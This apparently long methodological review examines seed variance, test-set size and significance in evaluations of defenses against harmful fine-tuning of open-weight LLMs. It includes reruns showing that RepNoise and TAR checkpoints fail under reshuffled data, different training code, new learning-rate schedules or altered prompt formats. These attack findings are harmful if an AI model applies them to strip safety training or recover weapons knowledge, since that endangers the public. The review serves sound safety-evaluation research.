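A standard deviation of 6.5 is large compared with many of the gaps in published tables. If the scores follow a bell curve, two random runs differ by about seven points on average, and the highest and lowest of 20 runs are about 24 points apart. This variation doesn't cast doubt on SEAM's own result, because SEAM averages 2.6 at that learning rate with a standard deviation of 0.7.

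Wang and colleagues report this spread only for SEAM and the undefended model, although their main comparison also includes RepNoise, Vaccine and other defenses. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SEAM's score is 6.6, 12.6, 0.0, 16.0 and 0.0 as the learning rate rises. Its standard deviation across seeds on Llama-2 never exceeds 1.2, which is too small to explain such jumps. SEAM may be less stable on the newer model, or the classifier may be scoring the gibberish from a collapsed model erratically.

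Fraser and colleagues studied a milder attack, in which the user's data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs and tested it on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, which measures the share of such requests a model fulfills.

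In the most extreme of many cases, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. This overstates the typical variation, but five seeds are unlikely to capture the full range.

They also tried to separate the randomness of training from the randomness of sampling answers. At temperature zero, any difference between the five models comes from their training. At temperature 0.7, where the nine-point range was measured, sampling adds more randomness. When they tested a single model five times at 0.7, its score still varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model refused a request for racist abuse on one attempt and complied on another.

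They also found that the fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across the five seeds overlapped so much that a team using one seed might have found the opposite.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* has the smallest set of repeats, with two runs of the default configuration of VaccineBooster, a combination of Vaccine and Booster. Neither run had a fixed seed. One is reported in the main table and the other in the tests of different settings. After the attack, the model refused 20% of the harmful prompts in one run and 40% in the other.

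With only ten test prompts, this 20-point gap is a difference of two refusals. Each run repeated the alignment, the attack and the sampling of answers, so the gap can't be traced to one stage. Some of the difference was there before the attack, though. The paper's summary scores imply that the keyword-based harm score before the attack was 24 in one run and 32 in the other.

The paper deserves credit for reporting both results and warning readers not to rank the methods by them. In the main table, the version with only Booster's mechanism refuses 50% of the prompts, 30 points more than the combined method. The difference is only ten points, or one prompt, when the combined method's second run is used instead. The moderation score, an outside measure of how harmful the answers are, changed little between the two runs, from 0.315 to 0.329. Booster's mechanism alone scored 0.401, so the combined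 method's advantage on that measure seems somewhat more reliable.

### Is the spread largest when an attack half succeeds?

The seed should affect the harmful score most when a model has lost only some of its refusals. A model that still refuses nearly everything, or almost nothing, has little room to vary. In between, the harmful score climbs quickly with more training. If refusals collapse slightly earlier with one seed than with another, the two scores will differ greatly at that point, but hardly at all much earlier or later.

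The table orders the available measurements by average score. The undefended chat model and SEAM have 20 seeds each, and the others have three.

| Model and attack | Average harmful score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama2-7B, before any attack | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| SEAM, learning rate 2e-5 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| One component of BECON, Qwen2-7B, SST2 with p = 0.2 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| BECON, 20 epochs | 25.6 | 1.7 |
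| RepNoise, 20 epochs | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| RepNoise, learning rate 5e-5 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| BECON, learning rate 5e-5 | 33.4 | 0.8 |
| Undefended Llama-2 chat, learning rate 2e-5 | 47.3 | 6.5 |
| Undefended Llama-2 chat, learning rate 5e-5 | 77.5 | 1.9 |
| Undefended Llama-2 chat, learning rate 2e-4 | 79.5 | 0.9 |

All the large spreads are in the middle of the table. The undefended chat model gives the cleanest comparison because only the learning rate changes. Its spread shrinks as the learning rate rises. This suggests that the scores are near their maximum, since a higher learning rate would normally make training less steady.

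But a middling score doesn't guarantee a large spread. BECON's average at the higher learning rate is almost the same as RepNoise's, and its standard deviation is about 25 times smaller. RepNoise must have some further source of instability, perhaps the random noise it uses during alignment or a sharp threshold beyond which its protection fails. With the first seed, its score jumps from 9.63 to 54.51 when the learning rate doubles from 5e-5 to 1e-4. The other two seeds had already given way at 5e-5. (Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the factor of 25 could be well off.)

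Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point range at fairly high scores, which is a partial exception. Their models, data and benchmark were different, and a score near 0.8 may not be close to the ceiling on their benchmark.

The pattern matters because the common recipe puts the undefended model where its score rises steeply with more user examples. In Huang and colleagues' SST2 experiments, the score climbs from 13.6 with 500 examples to 63.9 with 1,500 before it starts to level off. Near the default of 1,000 examples, adding 100 more raises the score by about five points. A seed that slightly speeds up the loss of refusals could therefore shift the baseline by several points.

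### Accidental repeats in the Booster paper

Papers that report no spread sometimes still include the same experiment in two tables. Tests of a method's settings often repeat the default configuration. They may also include a setting of zero that switches the method off, as λ = 0 and α = 0 do in Booster, which gives another SFT score.

A repeated number isn't necessarily a repeated run. Huang and colleagues give SFT a harmful score of 33.7 and an accuracy of 93.12% in four tables, so they almost certainly copied one result. When both scores differ, there were probably two runs. Their SST2 results contain several such cases:

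| Configuration | Equivalent to | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 33.7 | 93.12 |
| Booster with λ = 0 | SFT | 27.0 | 92.66 |
| Booster with α = 0 | SFT | 31.8 | 93.35 |
| Booster, main comparison | – | 8.3 | 93.23 |
| Booster with 5,000 harmful examples | Booster's default | 4.0 | 93.46 |

These tables list no exceptions to the paper's defaults, so their stated settings match. The tests of λ and α also include the main Booster result at the default values, which suggests that they used the same setup as that result.

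Some results look like repeats of the same experiment but used different settings, so it is essential to check the captions. Another table gives Booster a score of 26.6 with 1,000 user examples, more than three times the usual 8.3. But according to its caption, the alignment stage used 500 examples, a tenth of the default, so the gap doesn't measure seed variation.

Chance can explain the differences among the genuine repeats. The three SFT scores span 6.7 points, about the average gap between two runs of the undefended chat model in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Another possible explanation is that SFT has its own training script, which may differ from Booster's in some small way. The scores for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, where the penalty is weak, are 25.6 and 26.0, close to the 27.0 for λ = 0. All three are well below 33.7, which hints at a consistent difference between the scripts.

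The result for α = 0 complicates that explanation, because it is close to the SFT score and presumably also came from the Booster script. In theory, setting α to zero makes Booster's two harmful gradients identical, so they cancel. If the script uses dropout, each gradient comes from a slightly different network, so they don't cancel exactly, and λ multiplies the difference by five. A change of code, hardware or data sample between experiments could also have contributed. Without the seeds, readers can't separate these causes, but any of them could affect a comparison between two rows of the main table.

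Booster's advantage remains large because even its worse default score, 8.3, is almost 19 points below the best SFT score. The order of the weaker methods is much less certain, since RepNoise's 32.1 and Vaccine's 28.3 both fall within the range of the three SFT results.

The repeats also weaken the earlier evidence that Booster's default settings were not its best. The second run of the defaults scored 4.0, better than both settings that had seemed to beat them.

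Averaging over seeds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Nguyen and colleagues report two average scores for BECON with only its Booster-like component on Llama2-7B and GSM8K, 10.40 and 8.92 (lower is better), apparently using the same settings and three seeds each time. They compare the 8.92 with Booster's 9.06 and conclude that the component slightly improves on Booster, but using the 10.40 would have put Booster ahead.

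## How many prompts and runs does a ranking need?

A harmful score has two sources of statistical error. The test covers only some of the harmful prompts people might send, and using more prompts reduces this error. The experimenter also trains only one or a few of the models the same script could produce, and reducing that error takes more training runs.

### The error from a limited set of prompts

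Suppose a model would answer a fraction h of all possible test prompts harmfully. Count each flagged answer as 1 and each safe answer as 0. A single answer then has an average of h and a variance of h(1 − h). The harmful score is the mean of N such answers, and averaging N independent values divides the variance by N. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is therefore

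√(h(1 − h)/N)

Test sizes in this literature vary a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues test Booster on 1,000 harmful prompts. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) have a small GPT-4 model rate 150 answers from each of two prompt sets. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* uses ten prompts. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Prompts, N | Example | h = 0.1 | h = 0.3 | h = 0.5 |
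|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Booster, harmful score | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 699 | BECON, harmful score | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 150 | SafeTuneBed, each judged set | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 122 | Booster, accuracy on AlpacaEval | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 64 | a small test, for illustration | 3.8 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 10 | VaccineBooster, refusal rate | 9.5 | 14.5 | 15.8 |

About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so Vaccine's 28.3 on 1,000 prompts is consistent with a true value from about 25.5 to 31.1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, so a test set with many near-copies of the same question gives a less precise score than its size suggests.

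SafeTuneBed's judged score is an average rating from 1 to 5, so the formula doesn't apply directly. Its standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. The error is largest when the judge gives only 1s and 5s, which sets an upper limit. After training on Alpaca with 30% harmful data, Hossain and colleagues report ratings of 3.53 for ordinary LoRA, 3.28 for Vaccine and 2.01 for Lisa (lower is safer). The standard error of a difference between two of these ratings is at most about 0.23. Lisa's lead is much larger than that, but Vaccine's lead of 0.25 over ordinary LoRA could easily come from the choice of prompts.

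The AlpacaEval accuracies in the Booster experiments range from 41.35% to 45.67%, a spread of 4.3 points. With the stated 122 test questions, the standard error of a difference is 6.3 points, so the test can't rank the five methods. The stated test size may be wrong, because all five percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 208, and none do out of 122. Even with 208 questions, the standard error of a difference would be 4.9 points, still larger than the spread.

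With ten prompts, the formula is only a rough guide, and it fails when every answer is the same. All three defended models in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* refused all ten prompts before the attack, so the formula would give a standard error of zero. But a model that complied with one harmful request in four would still refuse all ten about 6% of the time. For a refusal rate of 50%, the paper gives a 95% interval of 24% to 76%, using a method better suited to small samples.

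### Four scores from the Booster experiments

At the default setting, SFT has a harmful score of 33.7, RepNoise 32.1, Vaccine 28.3 and Booster 8.3. The standard error of the difference between two methods' scores is the square root of the sum of their sampling variances. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 times this error. Two equally good methods would produce such a difference only 5% of the time.

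RepNoise beats SFT by 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the gap is 0.8 standard errors. Vaccine beats RepNoise by 3.8 points, or 1.9 standard errors, which falls just short of the threshold. Booster beats Vaccine by 20 points, or 12 standard errors. The choice of prompts could explain why RepNoise scored slightly better than SFT, which uses no defense, but it can't plausibly explain Booster's lead.

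### Comparing the answers prompt by prompt

This calculation assumes that the two methods were tested on unrelated sets of prompts. Experimenters normally give every method the same prompts, and a prompt that gets a harmful answer from one model is more likely to get one from another. A paired test accounts for this correlation by counting only the prompts on which one model's answer was harmful and the other's was safe.

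Let b be the number of prompts for which the judge flagged only RepNoise's answer, and c the number for which it flagged only Vaccine's. If the methods are equally safe, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, measures the imbalance in standard errors:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The judge flagged 321 of RepNoise's answers and 283 of Vaccine's, so b − c is 38. The two scores don't determine the number of disagreements, b + c. If the models' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 422 prompts, and z would be 1.9 as before. If they disagreed on only 200, z would be 2.7. Vaccine's lead is significant if they disagree on fewer than about 376 prompts, which would require their answers to be only mildly related.

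RepNoise's 16-answer lead over SFT would be significant only if the two models' results differed on at most 66 of the 1,000 prompts, which seems unlikely for two separately trained models.

A paired test requires the judge's label for every prompt and every method. Huang and colleagues report only the totals, as is usual. A file with 1,000 rows and one column per method would hold these labels, which experimenters already have when they calculate the scores.

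Pairing answers by prompt doesn't make up for having very few prompts. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Booster's mechanism alone kept five refusals out of ten and the combined method kept two. The paper applies Fisher's exact test, which treats the two groups of answers as unrelated, and gets a p-value of 0.35, far above the usual 0.05 threshold. A paired test would give 0.25 at best, if the combined method's two refusals were on prompts that the other model also refused. The paper estimates that distinguishing refusal rates of 50% and 20% would take about forty prompts per method, and distinguishing 50% and 40% would take several hundred.

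### More prompts can't replace more runs

With enough prompts, a paired test could prove that one particular Vaccine model is safer than one particular RepNoise model. It couldn't prove that Vaccine is the safer method, because another seed would have produced two different models. If σ is the standard deviation of the true score across seeds, the variance of a single measured score is approximately

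σ² + h(1 − h)/N

Adding prompts reduces only the variance from prompt sampling, h(1 − h)/N, and not the variance between seeds, σ². Averaging R runs divides σ² by R, but it reduces the prompt variance by less if every run uses the same prompts. For a single run, the two variances are equal when N = h(1 − h)/σ², which is about 230 prompts for a harmful score of 30% and a σ of 3 percentage points. With more prompts than that, the seed is the larger source of error.

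Huang and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds, so the example has to assume one. A standard deviation of three points is plausible, since those in the previous section range from about 1 for BECON to 6.5 for an undefended chat model, with RepNoise reaching 20. The table shows each gap divided by its standard error, first with prompt error alone and then with two possible seed spreads. Values above 1.96 are significant.

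| Comparison | Gap in points | Prompt error only | σ = 3 | σ = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise over SFT | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Vaccine over RepNoise | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Lisa over Vaccine | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Vaccine over SFT | 5.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Lisa over SFT | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Booster over Lisa | 15.4 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Booster over Vaccine | 20.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

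With a seed spread of 3 points, Booster's leads are still clearly significant and Lisa's lead over SFT is barely significant. Vaccine's advantage over no defense is no longer significant, though it seemed secure when only prompt error was counted. With a spread of 6.5 points, even Booster's lead over Lisa is not significant. That larger spread is probably too high for Booster, because models with very low harmful scores tend to vary less.

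Under the 3-point assumption, with one run per method on 1,000 prompts, the smallest gap that can be established between two methods scoring near 30 is about 9.2 points. Unlimited prompts would lower this minimum only to 8.3 points, while five runs per method on the original 1,000 prompts would lower it to about 5.5.

For some results, the number of test questions hardly matters. In Rosati and colleagues' relearning tests, the attack on one method, GradDiff, took 223 ± 248 steps at a learning rate of 5e-6. A longer test would measure each attacked model's knowledge more precisely, but the number of steps would still vary widely between attacks.

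### How many runs are enough?

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared the two errors directly in a study from another field, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7.

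The Greek study reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points and describes the variation from training as roughly twice as large, apparently by comparing the 7.7-point range with the 3.4. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7, and the standard deviation across seeds is about two and a half times that. The 3-point spread assumed in the Booster example is similarly about twice the sampling error of a score near 30. The Greek study measured accuracy on a much larger model, so it supports only the rough size of that assumption.

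The extra runs overturned five conclusions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written down. They then calculated how many runs each method would need for a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual significance level:

runs per method ≥ 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

The 3.24 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 1.28 for the 90% chance of detection. With their σ of 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40.

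The same formula gives the number of prompts if h(1 − h) replaces σ² and Δ is expressed as a fraction. The next table applies both versions to harmful scores near 30.

| True gap in points | Prompts, if seeds had no effect | Runs, σ = 3 | Runs, σ = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 440 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,760 | 8 | 36 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 48 | 222 |

Each column accounts for only one source of error, so a real experiment needs somewhat more prompts and runs than the table shows, although a paired test reduces the number of prompts needed. The usual 1,000 prompts are enough for gaps of ten points, but the usual single run is enough only for gaps of about twenty points, and only if results vary modestly between seeds.

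The number of runs also depends on σ, which is hard to measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their three runs are compatible with a σ between 2.3 and 27.7 points. Five runs with the same sample standard deviation would narrow the range to between 2.6 and 12.6 points. Three seeds are too few to rule out instability, though they can reveal it.

Results from different experiments can sometimes replace repeated seeds. In the Greek study, only one accuracy effect held up, a 6.9-point difference between two ways of training. It held up because it came from 15 separately trained models, and a test that randomly shuffled the models' labels gave a p-value of 0.0008.

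RepNoise appears to have similar support in the Booster experiments on SST2, where it scores below SFT at all five harmful ratios, by 0.1 to 6.2 points. If these were five independent experiments and the two methods were equally good, one or the other would score lower at all five ratios about 6% of the time. But if Huang and colleagues used one aligned checkpoint for all five ratios, the consistency would add little evidence.

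### The best of several noisy runs

Searching for good settings gives a method more than better settings. Suppose that k settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. An experimenter who runs each one once and reports the lowest harmful score will report a number that is too low. The average size of this advantage, assuming normally distributed errors, is:

| Settings tried, k | Advantage in standard deviations | In points, σ = 3 | In points, σ = 6.5 |
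|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.3 | 9.3 |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few tries. When σ is 3, a new method with eight tries gains more than four points over a baseline with one try, but less than one point over a baseline with five.

Huang and colleagues tried five values of ρ for Vaccine, and choosing the best of them could give it an advantage of about 3.5 points by luck alone. That could explain nearly all of Vaccine's 3.8-point lead over RepNoise, for which they report no search. The 3.5 points is an upper estimate, because the five values are surely not equally good, and a value with no real chance of scoring best doesn't add to the advantage from luck. Booster didn't benefit in this way, since its reported score isn't the lowest in its own search.

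Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting scores on another removes the advantage of lucky prompts but not of a lucky training seed. If a setting won because its seed happened to produce an unusually safe model, that model will also do well on new prompts. To remove this advantage too, the experimenter has to train the chosen setting again with new seeds and report only the new runs. This takes one extra run per method, or a few to also measure the spread across seeds.

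### What would the repeats cost?

Computing time, the usual objection to repeated runs, is a weak one for the common recipe, even when a team compares many methods. In Huang and colleagues' timings, a single run takes from 0.64 hours for SFT to 2.78 hours for RepNoise. Running all five methods once takes about 7 hours, and running them with five seeds takes about 36 hours.

If one checkpoint serves all five harmful ratios, the 25 models in the main SST2 comparison would take about 9 hours to train, or 46 hours with five seeds. These figures exclude the search for settings and the time to generate and judge the answers. Even if testing doubled the total, the five-seed comparison would take about four days on one machine.

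The experiments in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* would have been even easier to repeat. All of them, about ten training runs with their tests, took three hours on a single GPU, so five seeds would have taken 15 hours. The paper lists more prompts and more seeds as the first changes to make.

When alignment is slow and the attack is fast, it is tempting to align one model and attack it many times. With A aligned checkpoints and F attacks on each, the seed variance of the average is

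σ²(alignment)/A + σ²(attack)/(A × F)

Extra attacks shrink only the second term. For RepNoise, three checkpoints with three attacks each would take about 9 hours, compared with 14 for five complete runs. The better plan depends on which stage causes more of the variation, but either is more informative than nine attacks on a single checkpoint.

The objection is stronger for defenses that need more compute. On Llama-2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues report 2.6 hours for RepNoise, 2.7 for TAR and 5.7 for BECON, so running all three once takes 11 hours, and running them five times takes 55. They also attack the models for up to 100 epochs, five times the usual length, so the attack stage no longer takes negligible time. Even on this 7-billion-parameter model, RepNoise reserved 87 GB of memory in their tests, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

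Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the 36 hours for five seeds would become about 360 GPU-hours for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would also have to be split across several GPUs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and still didn't have enough compute for the 11 to 40 runs per method that their formula required.

Broad comparisons with a paid judge also become expensive. Hossain and colleagues test four methods on seven tasks at three levels of harmful data. That makes 84 models, and judging 300 answers from each takes 25,200 ratings. With five seeds, the total would be 126,000.

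A team that can't repeat every run could repeat each method at one default setting, chosen before seeing any results, and run the other settings once. The repeats would give a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds, though this may differ at other settings. The team could then report gaps smaller than the likely error as ties, which takes no extra computing.

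## What happens when outsiders rerun a published defense?

A defense can score poorly in a competing paper because the defense is weak or because the reimplementation is faulty. Outsiders can rule out a faulty reimplementation by attacking the checkpoint that the defense's developers released.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran two defenses for open-weight models, RepNoise and TAR. They chose these two because the developers of each had stated which attacks their defense should withstand and where it fails.

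### RepNoise with shuffled data

The released RepNoise model is a modified Llama-2-7B-chat. In the original tests, the attacker trained it for one pass over 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, at learning rates of 3e-5, 6e-5 and 8e-5. A small classifier then scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the reported result was the average score. The original code kept the training examples in a fixed order and always picked the model's most likely next word, so a rerun should give the same result.

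It did. With the original code and no added randomness, Qi and colleagues got the reported scores. They then turned on shuffling of the attacker's data and ran each attack with five seeds, keeping the same checkpoint, code, data, settings and classifier. The reported scores fell within the range of the new ones. At the two higher learning rates, however, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended chat model after the same attack. (Qi and colleagues plot these averages and ranges without printing the values, so readers can judge the spread only by eye.)

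The original score was therefore repeatable, but it applied to a single ordering of the data. All of Qi's runs attacked the same checkpoint, so randomness in the attack alone can determine whether RepNoise withstands it. This helps explain why RepNoise's scores varied so widely in Nguyen and colleagues' three-seed test.

An attacker can therefore keep trying seeds. If an attack works with one seed in five, five tries give a 67% chance of at least one success. But comparing RepNoise's worst run of five with a single run of a rival defense would be unfair.

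### The same attack in different code

Qi and colleagues next repeated the RepNoise attacks in their own code, which uses Hugging Face's standard trainer for supervised fine-tuning. The attacks became more consistent and more successful, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one.

The main text describes the trainer as the only difference between the two tests, but the appendix lists others. The new code calculated the training loss only on the answers, and the model sampled its test answers at random instead of always picking the most likely word. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from the trainer.

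The loss calculation probably mattered. The original attack code calculated the loss on every token, including the question and the padding, which is filler that makes the examples in a batch equally long. Part of the training therefore went into predicting filler instead of harmful answers. The fault was in the attack rather than in RepNoise, but a weakened attack can make a defense look stronger than it is.

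Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack RepNoise. They found that BeaverTails contains repeated questions with different answers and conflicting safety labels, and that the original filter used individual labels instead of a majority vote.

To check whether the overlap had affected their conclusion, they built an attack set of up to 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions. The two sets shared no examples with each other or with RepNoise's training data. RepNoise still gave no clear advantage over the undefended model. Nguyen and colleagues also tested on 699 prompts, possibly the same questions.

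RepNoise's weak scores in the Booster experiments may have come from a poor reimplementation, but that can't explain why its inventors' own checkpoint failed in Qi's tests. Qi's attacks differed in using only harmful data. Even so, a weak score for RepNoise is no longer good evidence that somebody reimplemented it badly.

### TAR and its average over 26 attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They use it mainly to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and they measure what remains with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%.

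They first push the model's representations of dangerous text towards random vectors. They then rehearse attacks in 750 training steps, each of which simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and changes the starting weights θ to reduce

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here E is the average over the simulated attacks. For dangerous knowledge, L₁ is low when the attacked model is still very uncertain about what comes next in dangerous text. L₂ is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms.

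Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity checkpoint, using the official code and five seeds for each. Tamirisa's team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. All three reported figures were within the range of the new runs. But the most successful run of each attack reached more than 60% accuracy, close to the original model's 71%.

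The official TAR code was supposed to shuffle the attack data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step could restore a fixed order or replace the user's seed with a default. They solved this by shuffling the data beforehand. In the published version of their TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues average each attack over three seeds. If those runs had the same fault, all three may have used the same data order, which would understate the variation.

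Qi's team also tried the standard Hugging Face trainer, which generally made the attacks steadier and more successful. When they then changed only the learning-rate schedule, an attack that had sometimes failed worked consistently.

Tamirisa and colleagues chose TAR's uncertainty-based loss because an earlier alternative hindered the simulated attacker only in the first few steps. Qi and colleagues saw something similar in the finished model, where the training loss rose sharply in the first steps under the original settings but not under the new schedule. TAR's resistance to these attacks may therefore depend on unstable early training, and the knowledge may still be in the model.

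Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that LoRA fine-tuning largely defeats TAR, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) confirmed it. For the first version of their study, Qi's team examined an earlier draft of the TAR paper, whose headline score was an average over 28 attacks. Only two used LoRA, while 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset. The score hid TAR's weakness to LoRA because an average depends heavily on how many near-copies of each attack it includes.

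The published TAR paper has the same difficulty with 26 attacks. In biosecurity, 18 of them leave accuracy at 30% or below, and six raise it above 50%. The average is 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The choice between the average and the strongest attack greatly changes TAR's lead over the four rival methods in the same tests:

| WMDP subject | TAR, average | Rivals, average | TAR, strongest attack | Rivals, strongest attack |
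|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 35.2 | 61.3 to 66.0 | 68 | 71 to 72 |
| Chemical security | 27.1 | 44.3 to 47.5 | 38 | 51 to 56 |
| Cybersecurity | 28.6 | 41.3 to 42.2 | 36 | 45 to 47 |

Lower scores are better here. In biosecurity, TAR leads by 26 points on average but by only three against the strongest attacks. In the other two subjects, it leads clearly both on average and against the strongest attacks, though these are the inventors' own results. Qi's team could test only biosecurity because it was the only subject with a released checkpoint.

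Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether TAR can protect refusals, with RepNoise as a baseline. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, 72.5% with no defense and 74.5% with RepNoise. But the RepNoise model was built on Llama-2-7B and the other two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the comparison with RepNoise mixes the effect of the defense with that of the base model. TAR's score is also given as 63.9% in the paper's table but 61.7% in its text.

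### A change of prompt format

For the first released TAR checkpoint, the standard WMDP test gave an accuracy close to guessing even before any attack. In that test, the question appears without the chat format that the model normally expects, and the answer is whichever of A, B, C and D the model considers most likely as the next token. Qi and colleagues added the chat format, the marker that normally opens a text, or both:

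| Prompt format | Undefended | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| With chat format | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| With opening marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| With both | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

The opening marker alone raised the first checkpoint's accuracy by almost 16 points. With the chat format, the model usually wrote a free-form answer instead of starting with a letter. When GPT-4o or human readers picked out the intended option from the full answer, accuracy rose above 45%. No fine-tuning had taken place, so the model must have kept much of the knowledge that the standard test missed.

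The chat format lowers the undefended model's scores by 15 to 23 points when the test uses only the next token, although its knowledge of biology is unchanged. A researcher who changed the format for one method and not for another could easily create a difference in their scores.

After Qi's team tested this checkpoint, Tamirisa's team released a second one. They explained that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities had contained a lot of biology, which they had removed. The second checkpoint stayed near 25% in every format.

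In exchange, it gave worse answers to harmless questions. When asked what microbiology is, it produced a string of unrelated words and code fragments. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, a small older language model, to measure the perplexity of the answers to 100 basic biology questions. Perplexity reflects how improbable GPT-2 found the answers, and higher values suggest less fluent text. It was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first checkpoint and 16.4 for the second.

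Both checkpoints also did badly on other tasks:

| Test | Undefended | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests fulfilled | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

These figures favor TAR because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the opening marker and kept the better score. In their weapons-knowledge experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues had measured ordinary ability with MMLU, which shows a loss of about ten points. MMLU needs only a single letter as an answer, so a model that can hardly write a coherent solution can still pass it. The rise on SORRY-Bench shows that removing dangerous knowledge had also weakened the model's general tendency to refuse.

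### Which of these were failures to reproduce?

None of the reruns contradicted a published number. The table separates the exact repeat in the first row from tests that changed something.

| What changed | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same scores as reported | – |
| Order of the attacker's data | Reported scores within the range, worst runs close to no defense at two of three learning rates | Reported scores within the range, worst runs above 60% |
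| Training code | As vulnerable as no defense | Attacks steadier and generally more successful |
| Learning-rate schedule | – | Attack succeeds consistently |
| Prompt format, with no attack | – | First checkpoint rises above 45%, second stays near 25% |
| Harmless training data | Harmful answers largely return | Dangerous knowledge largely returns |

Changing the order of the data hardly counts as a new condition, since the defense's developers had no reason to prefer one order to another. The reordered runs show that their result was one draw from a wide distribution. The remaining rows report whether the protection extends to situations the developers hadn't tried.

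The last row is evidence about how the defenses work. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. They fine-tuned the TAR model on data whose content it was supposed to keep, and its accuracy on the dangerous biology questions largely recovered. Neither dataset should have taught the models what the defenses were meant to remove, so it is more likely that the defenses left the information in place and only made it harder to reach.

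### What the defenders had claimed

According to Qi and colleagues, RepNoise's developers had warned that high learning rates could break the defense and that it might work only on harmful data similar to its own training data. The five-seed test stays within both limits because it uses the original data and learning rates. The test with harmless data goes beyond the second limit. Its result is evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information, but it does not contradict any promise of protection from training on harmless data.

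Tamirisa and colleagues state that TAR's robustness varies with LoRA-style methods and with some learning rates not used in its training. They argue that further training can patch such weaknesses one at a time. This may be true, but a later patch will not affect an attacker who has already downloaded the weights.

The published version of the paper also makes a narrower main claim. The draft that Qi's team examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the published version claims "hundreds of steps" and uses 500 by default. Qi's attacks ran for 1,000 steps, well within the draft's claim but longer than the attacks in the published version. The reason for the change is unclear, but the published paper thanks Qi and four co-authors for useful discussions.

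Qi's team consulted the developers of both defenses to confirm that its implementations were correct. It also used TAR's improved second checkpoint for its main results, as TAR's developers had requested, so the failures across seeds apply to that version.

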